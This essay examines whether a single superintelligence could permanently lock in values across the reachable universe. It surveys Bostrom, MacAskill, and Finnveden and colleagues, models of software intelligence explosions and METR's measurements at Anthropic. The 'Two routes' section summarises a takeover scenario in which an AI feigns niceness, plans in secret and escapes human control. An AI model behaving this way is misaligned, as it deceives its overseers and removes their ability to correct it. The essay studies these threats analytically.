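# Whether one superintelligence could lock in the long-run future of the reachable universe

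## The claim, its terms and its premises

Some writers on the long-term future argue that a single artificial intelligence, made on Earth and far more capable than people, could impose one set of values on everything that life from Earth will ever reach. Those values would hold for as long as usable resources last, which could be trillions of years. Such an event is usually called lock-in, meaning that far fewer long-run outcomes remain probable after it than before.

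Accepting this claim means accepting several premises, ranging from a forecast of how fast AI improves to some cosmology. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), the most detailed treatment of the subject, lists four other pictures of the far future: humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years; Darwinian pressure pushes life toward whatever reproduces best; moral reflection leads intelligent beings to one particular goal; or their choices stay unpredictable forever, so that nothing settles. On the lock-in view, the most important features of the future are open now but could settle fairly soon, in any of many different ways.

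### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar: AI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. (Definitions of AGI vary. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), mean AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

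Programmers could in principle write such a system rule by rule, but in practice developers train a neural network, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well. A system made this way is a grown AI, and its behaviour doesn't follow from a set of rules that its developers wrote and understand. Lock-in requires stable goals, but nobody wrote down the goals of a grown AI. Finnveden and colleagues concede that people know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about doing the same with one another.

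In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton need not be a dictatorship. It could be a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost invisible and only enforced a few background rules. Even a world whose inhabitants all came to hold the same values would count. But a world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, so what counts as a singleton depends on how far life has spread.

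A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and power large enough to take complete control of the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. The holder of such a lead could use it to form a singleton, or could choose not to use it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one use, which is to stop all other AI programmes by force.

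A light cone is everything that a signal leaving here now could ever affect, though writers on this subject use the term loosely to mean all the resources that Earth-originating life could obtain. The reachable universe is the part of space that a traveller leaving now at nearly the speed of light could reach despite the expansion of the universe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts it at about 10 billion galaxies.

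### Where the argument came from

The oldest part of the argument comes from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion. His reasoning covers the machines' capability, but not who would hold power afterwards or for how long.

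Bostrom took up power and duration forty years later, suggesting that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it head off every internal challenge. He thought a breakthrough in AI could produce a singleton, as could one in molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) connected this idea to Good's intelligence explosion, arguing that the first project to reach superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage and could make its control permanent by disabling the competition. Critics have disputed the step from a lead to permanent control. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), for instance, accepts that such a system might gain permanent control but denies that any of the arguments makes this certain.

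Around 2021 attention moved from how an AI might take control to how any outcome could be made to last. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, assumed that stable, goal-directed AGI exists and considered whether it could fix its values permanently. In August 2022 MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought the idea to general readers. It compares the present to molten glass, which can still be shaped but will set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) singles out the historical pattern behind that comparison, "early plasticity, later rigidity", as contentious. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel wrote with two co-authors, followed in October.

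MacAskill returned to the subject in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He was responding to the view that, extinction aside, the effects of anything done today will eventually fade. By persistent path-dependence he means effects that could easily have been otherwise, last about as long as civilisation does, and predictably change its value. He defines lock-in as a large amount of persistent path-dependence.

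### The six premises

The argument for the full claim runs as follows.

1. One AI system gains capability fast enough to pull far ahead of everyone else.
2. Its lead becomes control of the world.
3. It can keep its goals unchanged, in itself and in its copies and successors.
4. Nothing on Earth dislodges it, whether revolt, disaster or new technology.
5. It reaches most of what anyone from Earth could reach, and stays united as it spreads.
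6. Different starting values would have led to different futures.

One goal that Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI could store is making sure that people revere a particular religion. Suppose an AI with this goal pulls ahead and takes over, as in premises 1 and 2. If premise 3 fails, the AI keeps ruling, but ten thousand years later it may be pursuing an entirely different goal. If premise 4 fails, the regime ends and the enforced worship ends with it. If premise 5 fails, Earth remains devout, but its colonies follow their own values, or nobody from Earth ever visits other stars.

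Premise 6 is needed because all the other premises could hold even if any other winner would have produced the same future. The future would then be fixed, but the identity of the winner would have made no difference to it. The moral convergence and Darwinian pictures both challenge this premise, because in both, civilisation tends toward the same outcome from many starting points.

Older statements of the argument combine several of these steps. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, restates Bostrom's case as a chain in which machine intelligence is easy to improve, so an intelligence explosion follows, so one system gains a decisive strategic advantage, so that system determines the fate of "the world and universe". The last link covers premises 2 through 5. Bostrom did offer some support for it. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of his sixth chapter, he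 defined a threshold of ability above which a patient, internally united agent without opponents could take over much of the accessible universe, and judged that human intelligence already passes it. But the definition assumes from the start that the agent is united and unopposed.

Because the full claim needs every premise, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give all six together about 26%. (The 80% is only there to show the arithmetic.)

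### Two routes

The takeover route, in which one AI wins alone, is the one that uses all six premises. *Superintelligence 8* gives Bostrom's version in stages. Researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. It becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, and perhaps exceeds the rest of civilisation combined at things like strategy, hacking and social manipulation. It plans in secret while pretending to be nice, escaping human control if it has to. Then it acts in the open. If it wins, its values prevail, whether or not anyone chose them.

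In the institution route, people, such as those running a dominant state, a company or a coalition, use AGI to create the lock-in. The Forethought essay describes a hypothetical global hegemon that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The hegemon trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, ensures that every military and police robot also obeys it, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. It periodically reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems have not strayed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

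The institution route does not need premise 1. Finnveden and colleagues assume AI of roughly human level and say that superintelligence doesn't seem important to their arguments. Their condition is that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The control in premise 2 could therefore come about by treaty, rather than by someone using a technical lead to seize the world.

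This route instead requires success at alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended. In the takeover story, the AI often wins because alignment failed, but it still has to keep its own goals stable and pass them on to whatever it builds next, as premise 3 requires. Finnveden and colleagues add that if people keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, the likely alternative to stable human institutions is rule by misaligned AI, not business as usual.

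The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the two routes are so separate. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the only scenario in it that seemed remotely able to produce a permanent takeover was Bostrom's "foom", a sudden runaway improvement in one AI, which Hanson thinks unlikely. Two months later, Finnveden and colleagues published a case that doesn't depend on foom. Still, Hanson has a point about likelihood. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn small leads into decisive ones, which is a large part of why he thinks a hegemon might appear at all. So fast progress would make the institution route easier to start, even though the route doesn't require it.

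(There might also be lock-in with nobody in charge. If holding territory became much cheaper than taking it, many powers could each keep what they had indefinitely. That would settle the future without any singleton.)

### Could, would and should

Whether lock-in could happen, whether it would and whether it should are separate questions, and the main sources concentrate on different ones.

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about whether lock-in could happen. Finnveden and colleagues consider technology that well-resourced actors could reasonably develop if they wanted stability, perhaps some time after the first AGI. They acknowledge that perhaps almost no humans would want to build an ultra-stable institution whose goal they couldn't later change.

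Two estimates bear on whether lock-in would happen, as opposed to whether it could, but neither is a probability that one superintelligence locks in the future of the reachable universe. In 2005, Bostrom thought Earth-originating life would more likely than not eventually form a singleton of some kind. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value (roughly, how widely it might range between terrible and excellent) to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

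On whether lock-in should happen, Bostrom holds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It might end arms races and prevent a ruinous scramble to colonise space. But unlike a single state, a singleton that went bad would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Finnveden and colleagues similarly say that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but that some stability may be necessary to protect basic rights or to stop someone else from locking in bad values later.

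### Three strengths of the claim

The claim can mean control of Earth for millions of years, control of a galaxy, or control of the whole reachable universe. People who argue about lock-in can easily have different versions in mind.

Control of Earth alone requires the least. It needs no starships, and a ruler content with one planet could stop all growth and invention, which would remove many occasions for its values to change. This is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. They are less confident about trillions of years, because space travel, unforeseen physical events and, above all, alien civilisations become relevant. Leaving aliens out, they think stability for that long is more likely than not to be possible, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. These judgements concern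 how long a society could last, so they leave open how much space one set of values could cover.

Distance sets the two larger sizes apart. A radio message can travel between any two points on Earth in a fraction of a second, but it takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a ruler of the galaxy would have to rely on distant agents who act for very long periods without instructions. Across the reachable universe, cosmic expansion would eventually cut many settled regions off from one another for good. Bostrom allows for many singletons in the universe, provided that they are out of causal contact. At the largest size, then, "stays united" in premise 5 has to mean that branches which will never hear from each other again keep the same values, since they couldn't all obey one headquarters.

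## What it means for a future to be locked in

Most people would call the future locked in if branches of civilisation that can never contact one another all kept the same values forever. It is less clear whether the future would be locked in if the branches' values differed but never changed, or if a ruler could change course at any time but never did. That depends on the definition, and at least four are in use.

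### Four definitions

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes key aspects of a civilisation's future as locked in when they are "almost impossible to change". He uses the phrase informally, while discussing dystopias from which humanity could never recover. *Value lock-in*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, similarly describes a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future.

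Riedel's definition from 2021 is narrower. According to Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, Riedel held that if an AGI forms a singleton and its values don't change over time, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it applies to all Earth-originating life. (The word "global" can mislead here. An AI that ruled Earth before anyone had left would already meet the condition, so global lock-in in this sense requires no control of other stars.)

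A year later, Riedel, Finnveden and colleagues dropped the requirement for a singleton. Their definition requires only that, at a particular time, notable uncertainty about some feature of the long-term future falls significantly. The feature can be anything of some importance. When it is values, they call the change global value lock-in. Powerful actors might have ended up with any of many different values before lock-in, but afterward they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. This is weaker than the claim about one superintelligence, which needs a single set of values everywhere, because the subset could still contain several value systems.

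MacAskill's persistent path-dependence requires effects that are contingent (they could easily have been otherwise), persistent (they last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime) and significant (they predictably change civilisation's value). He considers Finnveden's definition of lock-in the best he knows of, but says in a note to *Better Futures*, Forethought's collected version of his essay series, that the term caused a lot of confusion in his drafts.

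These last two definitions differ on how long a lock-in must last. Finnveden and colleagues count a value lock-in that ends before civilisation does, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects the value of the long-run future. Suppose an AI rules Earth for ten million years and then falls, and civilisation carries on for a trillion years. The AI's reign would take up one hundred-thousandth of that time. That is hardly a meaningful fraction, so MacAskill's second condition fails unless the effects of the reign outlast it. Finnveden and colleagues' definition could still apply. The choice of definition therefore matters most for the smallest version of the claim, control of Earth for millions of years.

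### Whose uncertainty?

Finnveden's definition depends on probabilities, so it matters whose probabilities they are. If they could be anyone's, lock-in would happen whenever somebody believed that it had, as Finnveden explained in 2023 to Future Matters, a newsletter about the long-term future. Fully objective probabilities are also a problem, because if physics is deterministic, every outcome may have had an objective probability of 0 or 1 from the start, in which case nothing could ever *become* locked in.

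Finnveden and colleagues use what they call a pseudo-objective probability, which is the probability an observer would assign after watching the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. This observer knows far more than anyone alive, but still treats as random things that are effectively unpredictable, like the weather or the exact DNA of future people.

Suppose a world government has just put an AI in charge of enforcing its constitution, and its engineers give the constitution a 50% chance of lasting a million years. If they are unsure only because they can't tell whether the AI's design is sound, the informed observer, who can tell, would put the chance close to either 100% or 0%. The engineers should then think there is a 50% chance that the constitution is already locked in. But if the constitution's survival depends on a close vote among people not yet born, even the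 informed observer would say 50%, so the constitution is not locked in.

### Five hard cases

The table shows how five awkward cases come out if one reads each definition literally. The last column is MacAskill's persistent path-dependence.

| Case | Ord | Riedel | Finnveden and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A ruler could change course but never will | Depends whose options count | Yes, if the ruler is an AGI singleton | Yes | Yes |
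| Independent colonists scatter, making coordination impossible | Yes | No | Yes | If it predictably changes the future's value |
| Boom and bust alternate forever | Yes | No | Yes | If it was avoidable and affects the future's value |
| A society still reflects but has nearly settled its views | No | Only if it is an AGI singleton | Yes | If it could easily have settled elsewhere |

Extinction seems a clear case of lock-in because it eliminates so many possible futures at once. Ord lists it, along with the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, among the ways of "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Riedel's definition excludes it, since an extinct species leaves no singleton and no values. This exclusion is reasonable in a definition of *value* lock-in, but it means the definition can't cover lock-in in general.

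Still, human extinction may determine less about the long-run future than one would think. MacAskill believes that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth stays habitable. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. On his view, then, human extinction affects who occupies this part of space more than whether anyone does.

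Finnveden and his co-authors rejected Ord's wording because of the case of a ruler who could change course but never will. The ruler could change everything with a single order, while the ruler's subjects can change almost nothing, so one first has to decide whose options count. That is hard when the ruler is an AI designed to dislike certain changes. An AI built to enforce a religion, for example, has the authority to stop but won't, because it wants to continue. The worship continues whether one calls this inability or unwillingness. MacAskill regards such cases as among the central ones that the term "lock-in" should cover, and a definition that leaves them out is a poor fit for a debate about AI.

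Ord might well agree, since Formation Research reports that his unrecoverable dystopias include "desired" ones, where people are misguided in wanting the world they have. These people could presumably change their world if they wanted to, so Ord's examples are broader than his phrase.

The words "never will" have to be a prediction, though, not just a description of how things turned out. MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay that a global dictator might later give up power, or reflect at length and come to hold different values, so a dictatorship doesn't by itself reduce the future to one possibility. He thinks it would still narrow the range, because a dictator would probably want to entrench his power and would never have to listen to an opposing argument.

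The example of the scattering colonists comes from Finnveden and colleagues. Many independent groups send out waves of colonisation in different directions, until coordination between them is permanently infeasible. Nobody's values have won, but a singleton can never form. Ord's wording covers this case well, since nobody can call the colonists back, but Riedel's excludes it because it requires a singleton for lock-in.

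The scattering does not by itself lock in values, because the colonists may keep changing their minds. But if each colony can defend its territory indefinitely and keeps its founding values, the mix of values is fixed, even though no single set prevails. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) describes another possibility, in which advanced societies keep competing militarily and the most productive, hard-working and aggressive digital beings end up populating most of the galaxy. Nobody would have chosen that outcome or be in control of it, but a well-informed observer could predict it. Karnofsky treats it as an alternative to lock-in, a term he uses for governments or coalitions fixing whatever properties they choose. Under Finnveden's definition, however, it would be lock-in, as long as there had been real doubt beforehand about whether it would happen.

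A permanent cycle of boom and bust is a hard case for any definition of lock-in that requires something to stay the same, because neither prosperity nor poverty lasts. Finnveden gave such a definition in his interview with Future Matters, saying that a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Formation Research based its definition on his and added error bounds, so that the Great Wall of China counts as locked in even though some of its bricks have moved.

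Lock-in can be modeled with a Markov process, in which a system jumps at random between states, with odds that depend only on its current state. An absorbing state is one that the system can't leave. If boom always gives way to bust and bust to boom, neither state is absorbing, but the two together form a closed set, meaning that a society that enters either one will never be in a third state.

One could keep the simpler definition by counting the cycle itself as the lasting feature, but almost any society looks stable if it is described loosely enough. Forethought gives the example of a "common-sense utopia" that persists for thousands of years. Few people would intuitively call it locked in, but under a loose enough description it is a single state that persists.

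The written definition in *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem because it only requires the range of long-run outcomes to shrink, and nothing has to stay constant. It therefore also covers MacAskill's example of the United States or China becoming the global hegemon after the creation of aligned superintelligence. He expects that the winner's system of government might change dramatically over time, but that it could still matter in the far future which of the two had won.

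Ord's wording works better than Finnveden and colleagues' definition in only one case, that of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind but is unlikely to because it has already reflected so much. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish this society from a rash decision to lock in one person's current best guess, since an informed observer would give change a low probability in both cases. On Ord's wording, only the rash decision, if effectively enforced, counts as lock-in, because the thoughtful society can still change.

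MacAskill's contingency condition only sometimes distinguishes views reached through careful reflection from a rash decision. If every society that reflected carefully would have reached the same views, those views couldn't easily have been different, so there is no path-dependence. But two equally careful societies might settle on different views, in which case those views meet the condition, as the rash decision does.

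The probability of change doesn't show why change is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thoughtful society has a 1% chance of ever meeting a good argument it hasn't already considered, and would certainly follow it. A dogmatic regime has a 50% chance of meeting such an argument, and a 2% chance of following it if it does. Each has a 1% chance of changing its mind because of a new argument, but only the thoughtful society is open to persuasion. Finnveden and his co-authors allow that an institution can be stable against some things and not others, so they could describe the thoughtful society as stable against everything except good arguments.

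### Lock-in by degrees

Forethought points out that lock-in has no sharp cutoff, because there is no exact threshold for "notable" uncertainty or for a "significant" reduction in it.

Suppose that eight value systems are equally likely to prevail in the long run. The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome and the result is in bits. Eight equally likely outcomes carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, as much as three tosses of a fair coin. Now an event, such as one coalition gaining control of most of the world's military robots, raises one value system to 90% and leaves the other seven to share the remaining 10% equally. The uncertainty falls to

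−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ (0.1/7) ≈ 0.14 + 0.61 = 0.75 bits.

So the event removes three quarters of the uncertainty. A weaker event that ruled out four of the eight systems and left the others equally likely would leave 2 bits. A stronger one that raised the leading system's probability to 99% would leave about 0.11 bits. All three events reduce the range of futures, and any exact number of bits chosen as the start of lock-in would be arbitrary. Lock-in can also build up in stages rather than happen at a single moment.

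The probabilities in the example have to be the informed observer's. If one value system had already won in secret and a newspaper then reported it, readers' uncertainty might drop from 3 bits to 0.75, but the future would be no more locked in than before.

Entropy also doesn't measure how much the outcomes differ. If the eight systems were slightly different tax codes, the uncertainty would still be 3 bits, but it would hardly matter which prevailed. MacAskill's significance condition addresses this. For the same reason, his forecast for this century is about the variance in the future's value, which depends on how much the outcomes differ in value as well as how probable each one is.

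### What might be locked in

People who talk about lock-in may have in mind a ruler, a constitution, a set of values or a procedure for revising values, and any of these could last without the others.

A ruler's values could change while it remained in power, or persist after it was gone. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular individual or regime persists. He suggests that once people can choose the preferences of the beings they create, each generation might build the prevailing moral norms into the next, even without a dictator. So a superintelligence wouldn't have to survive to lock in its values, as long as it handed over to a series of successors that kept them.

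A constitution fixes certain rules and leaves people free to act within them. How much of the future it settles depends on what those rules are. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI could store goals such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which could hold forever and leave nearly everything else about the future undecided. A constitution can also carry values forward, and MacAskill thinks the American Founding Fathers may turn out to have done this on a very large scale. The liberal values they wrote into the US Constitution have persisted in recognisable form for over 250 years, and if the US won the race to superintelligence, AGI-enforced institutions based on those values might preserve them for far longer.

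The last possibility is to lock in a procedure. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The procedure might be certain to last while its results remained uncertain. In the example with eight value systems, if the procedure were equally likely to lead to any of them, all 3 bits of uncertainty would remain.

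Some procedures leave less room. Another goal on their list is to always do what a particular group of humans would have wanted. This is a method for reaching decisions, but someone who knew the group well could predict many of those decisions, so adopting it could settle the future almost as firmly as a written list of values would. At the other extreme is what Karnofsky calls "true dynamism", a world that might take deliberate and lasting measures to enforce some diversity and even randomness. Those measures would themselves be locked in, to prevent anything else from being locked in.

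## Whether AI capability could rise fast enough for one system to pull far ahead

Even if machines can design better machines, as Good argued, progress might not keep speeding up. Suppose each improvement takes ten times as much work to find as the one before, while each new machine works only twice as fast as its predecessor. Each improvement then takes five times as long as the last, so progress slows down. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. It also depends on who makes the progress, because no system pulls ahead if every developer's systems improve together.

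### How AI speeds up AI research

AI developers can improve their systems by using more computer chips or by writing better software. Software here includes the design of the neural network, the training methods, the data and the programs that surround a trained network. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that since 2019, better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from that year, by a factor of 700.

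Finding better software is research, and AI systems already do part of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all of it, from posing research questions to testing finished systems. Developers could then run several orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and the pace of progress would jump. Progress might then keep accelerating, because the automated researchers would produce software that let the same chips do even more research.

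Eth and Davidson call the runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. They think it could produce dramatically more capable AI within months on a fixed stock of chips. Because it wouldn't need new chip factories, it avoids the objection, often raised by sceptics of explosive progress, that AI can't build them overnight.

In 2008, long before anyone could measure the speed of such a process, Robin Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought one project could find a few deep insights, after which its AI might improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world would hardly matter. Hanson replied that useful innovations mostly come in small pieces from many places, and that their makers trade and copy them, so one project was unlikely to outgrow everyone else combined.

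Ten years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that would be far faster than any growth in history. He argued that somebody will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anybody builds one that is excellent at it, so the effects should appear gradually. AI has begun to speed up research well before it can do the whole job, much as Christiano expected, but progress that starts gradually could still become very fast later.

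### The threshold for an explosion

Eth and Davidson's model depends on *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the work ever done in the field. If a field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far, and another 1,000 would make its software four times as capable, then *r* is 2, because one doubling of input doubles capability twice.

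Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and software twice as capable does twice as much research per month. Let S be software capability and I be cumulative input, so S is proportional to Iʳ.

1. For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one did.
3. After each doubling, the AI researchers get through twice as much research per month.
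4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous one.

If *r* is below 1, this factor is above 1 and progress slows, while an *r* above 1 means progress speeds up. The table shows ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as capable. It assumes the first doubling takes four months, which is an invented figure.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
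|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 58 months | about 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |

When *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. Measured against the first, their lengths are 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on, and the total never exceeds about 3.4. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into a little under 14 months here, about 3.4 times the length of the first. Nobody takes this literally, because a chip can perform only so many operations per second and every task has some most efficient way to do it. The sum means that progress keeps accelerating until a physical limit or something else outside the model stops it.

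Progress would continue even at a value of 0.7. The slowdown would start from the high pace that full automation had just produced, so the first few doublings could still come much faster than human researchers could have managed.

One can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software capability by the growth rate of research input, as long as both have been growing steadily. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research input. They concluded that software capability has probably grown faster than research input, which would put *r* above 1.

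Cunningham and colleagues calculate nearly the same ratio, but they count both chips and people as research input. They assume that algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability) and research input have both tripled each year. That gives a ratio of exactly 1, which is the threshold.

That figure deserves little weight. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If research input triples each year, the lowest estimate gives an *r* of ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37, and the highest gives ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Every row of the table falls inside that range. All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research, and *r* could change as the easy discoveries run out.

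### Hard ideas, scarce chips and slow training

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes an ever larger research effort. This is true of AI too, and *r* already includes the effect. If ideas did not get harder to find, even a constant research staff could keep software growing exponentially. The effect is a common objection to fast AI progress, but the objection holds only if the difficulty rises fast enough to push *r* below 1, and estimates differ on whether it does.

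Experiments are a bigger problem, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they had no chips to spare for experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether better software also lets the same chips run more useful experiments. If labour and experiments count equally, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by √2. If better software only added labour, *r* would then have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. But if it also doubled the number of useful experiments, effort would double as before, and the threshold would return to 1. Eth and Davidson point to this second effect, noting that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient.

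Better judgement about which experiments to run would also help. TasteVal, a test that appeared in October 2026, measures how efficiently a system chooses experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's comparison of its Claude models with human researchers at making research decisions. Models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat them 64% of the time. So the shortage of chips probably limits progress less than it would if AI could only carry out other people's plans.

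One version of the chip objection holds even if judgement is good. Some research suggests that algorithmic advances help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training, and progress then stops until more chips arrive. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same data, which is that developers looked for algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have ever more chips, and might have looked for different ones if their stock had been fixed.

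Training time also limits the pace of progress. If every new generation needs a three-month training run, AI researchers can't produce one every week. Eth and Davidson answer that the runs can get shorter, since an algorithm that needs half as much computing can train an equally good model in half the time. A developer that uses efficiency gains to shorten training has less left to make the model more capable, so I expect training time to slow an intelligence explosion even if it doesn't prevent one.

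Finally, AI may improve some parts of the process and not others. Suppose two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs to a hundredth. The total falls by only about half, and improving that step further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls at the steps AI hasn't learned to improve.

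### What METR measured at Anthropic

Early attempts to measure AI's effect on research mostly tested programmers, counted code or asked people for their impressions. In an early 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. That result is now out of date. METR began a follow-up trial with newer tools, but many programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, so the results were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

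AI companies' own figures were more dramatic but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI helped them as much as doing everything, including meetings, four times as fast would.

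METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies less on impressions because it tracks how fast the models improve. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay for the work but let METR use its models for free.

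METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's scale may have underrated the company's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks,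 but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the acceleration came mainly from AI working with people, not from the fully automated research in Eth and Davidson's model.

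Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum scores on its benchmarks, so the benchmarks are becoming less useful for measuring further progress. Still, the published scores are more than the opinions of enthusiastic staff, and they are the best public evidence that the feedback loop has begun to affect the pace of progress.

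In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Suppose software and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates that software progress would need to be two to three times faster.

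Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better software. If experiments matter as much as labour and their number grows only at its old rate, making software progress two to three times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

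These numbers depend on a simple model, as Cotra acknowledges. They also partly support the sceptics, because if researchers work ten times as fast but progress only doubles in speed, then the limited supply of chips and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas offset most of what AI contributes.

### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Acceleration and self-sustaining acceleration are different. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

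- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort;
- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability;
- the percentage rise in AI capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.

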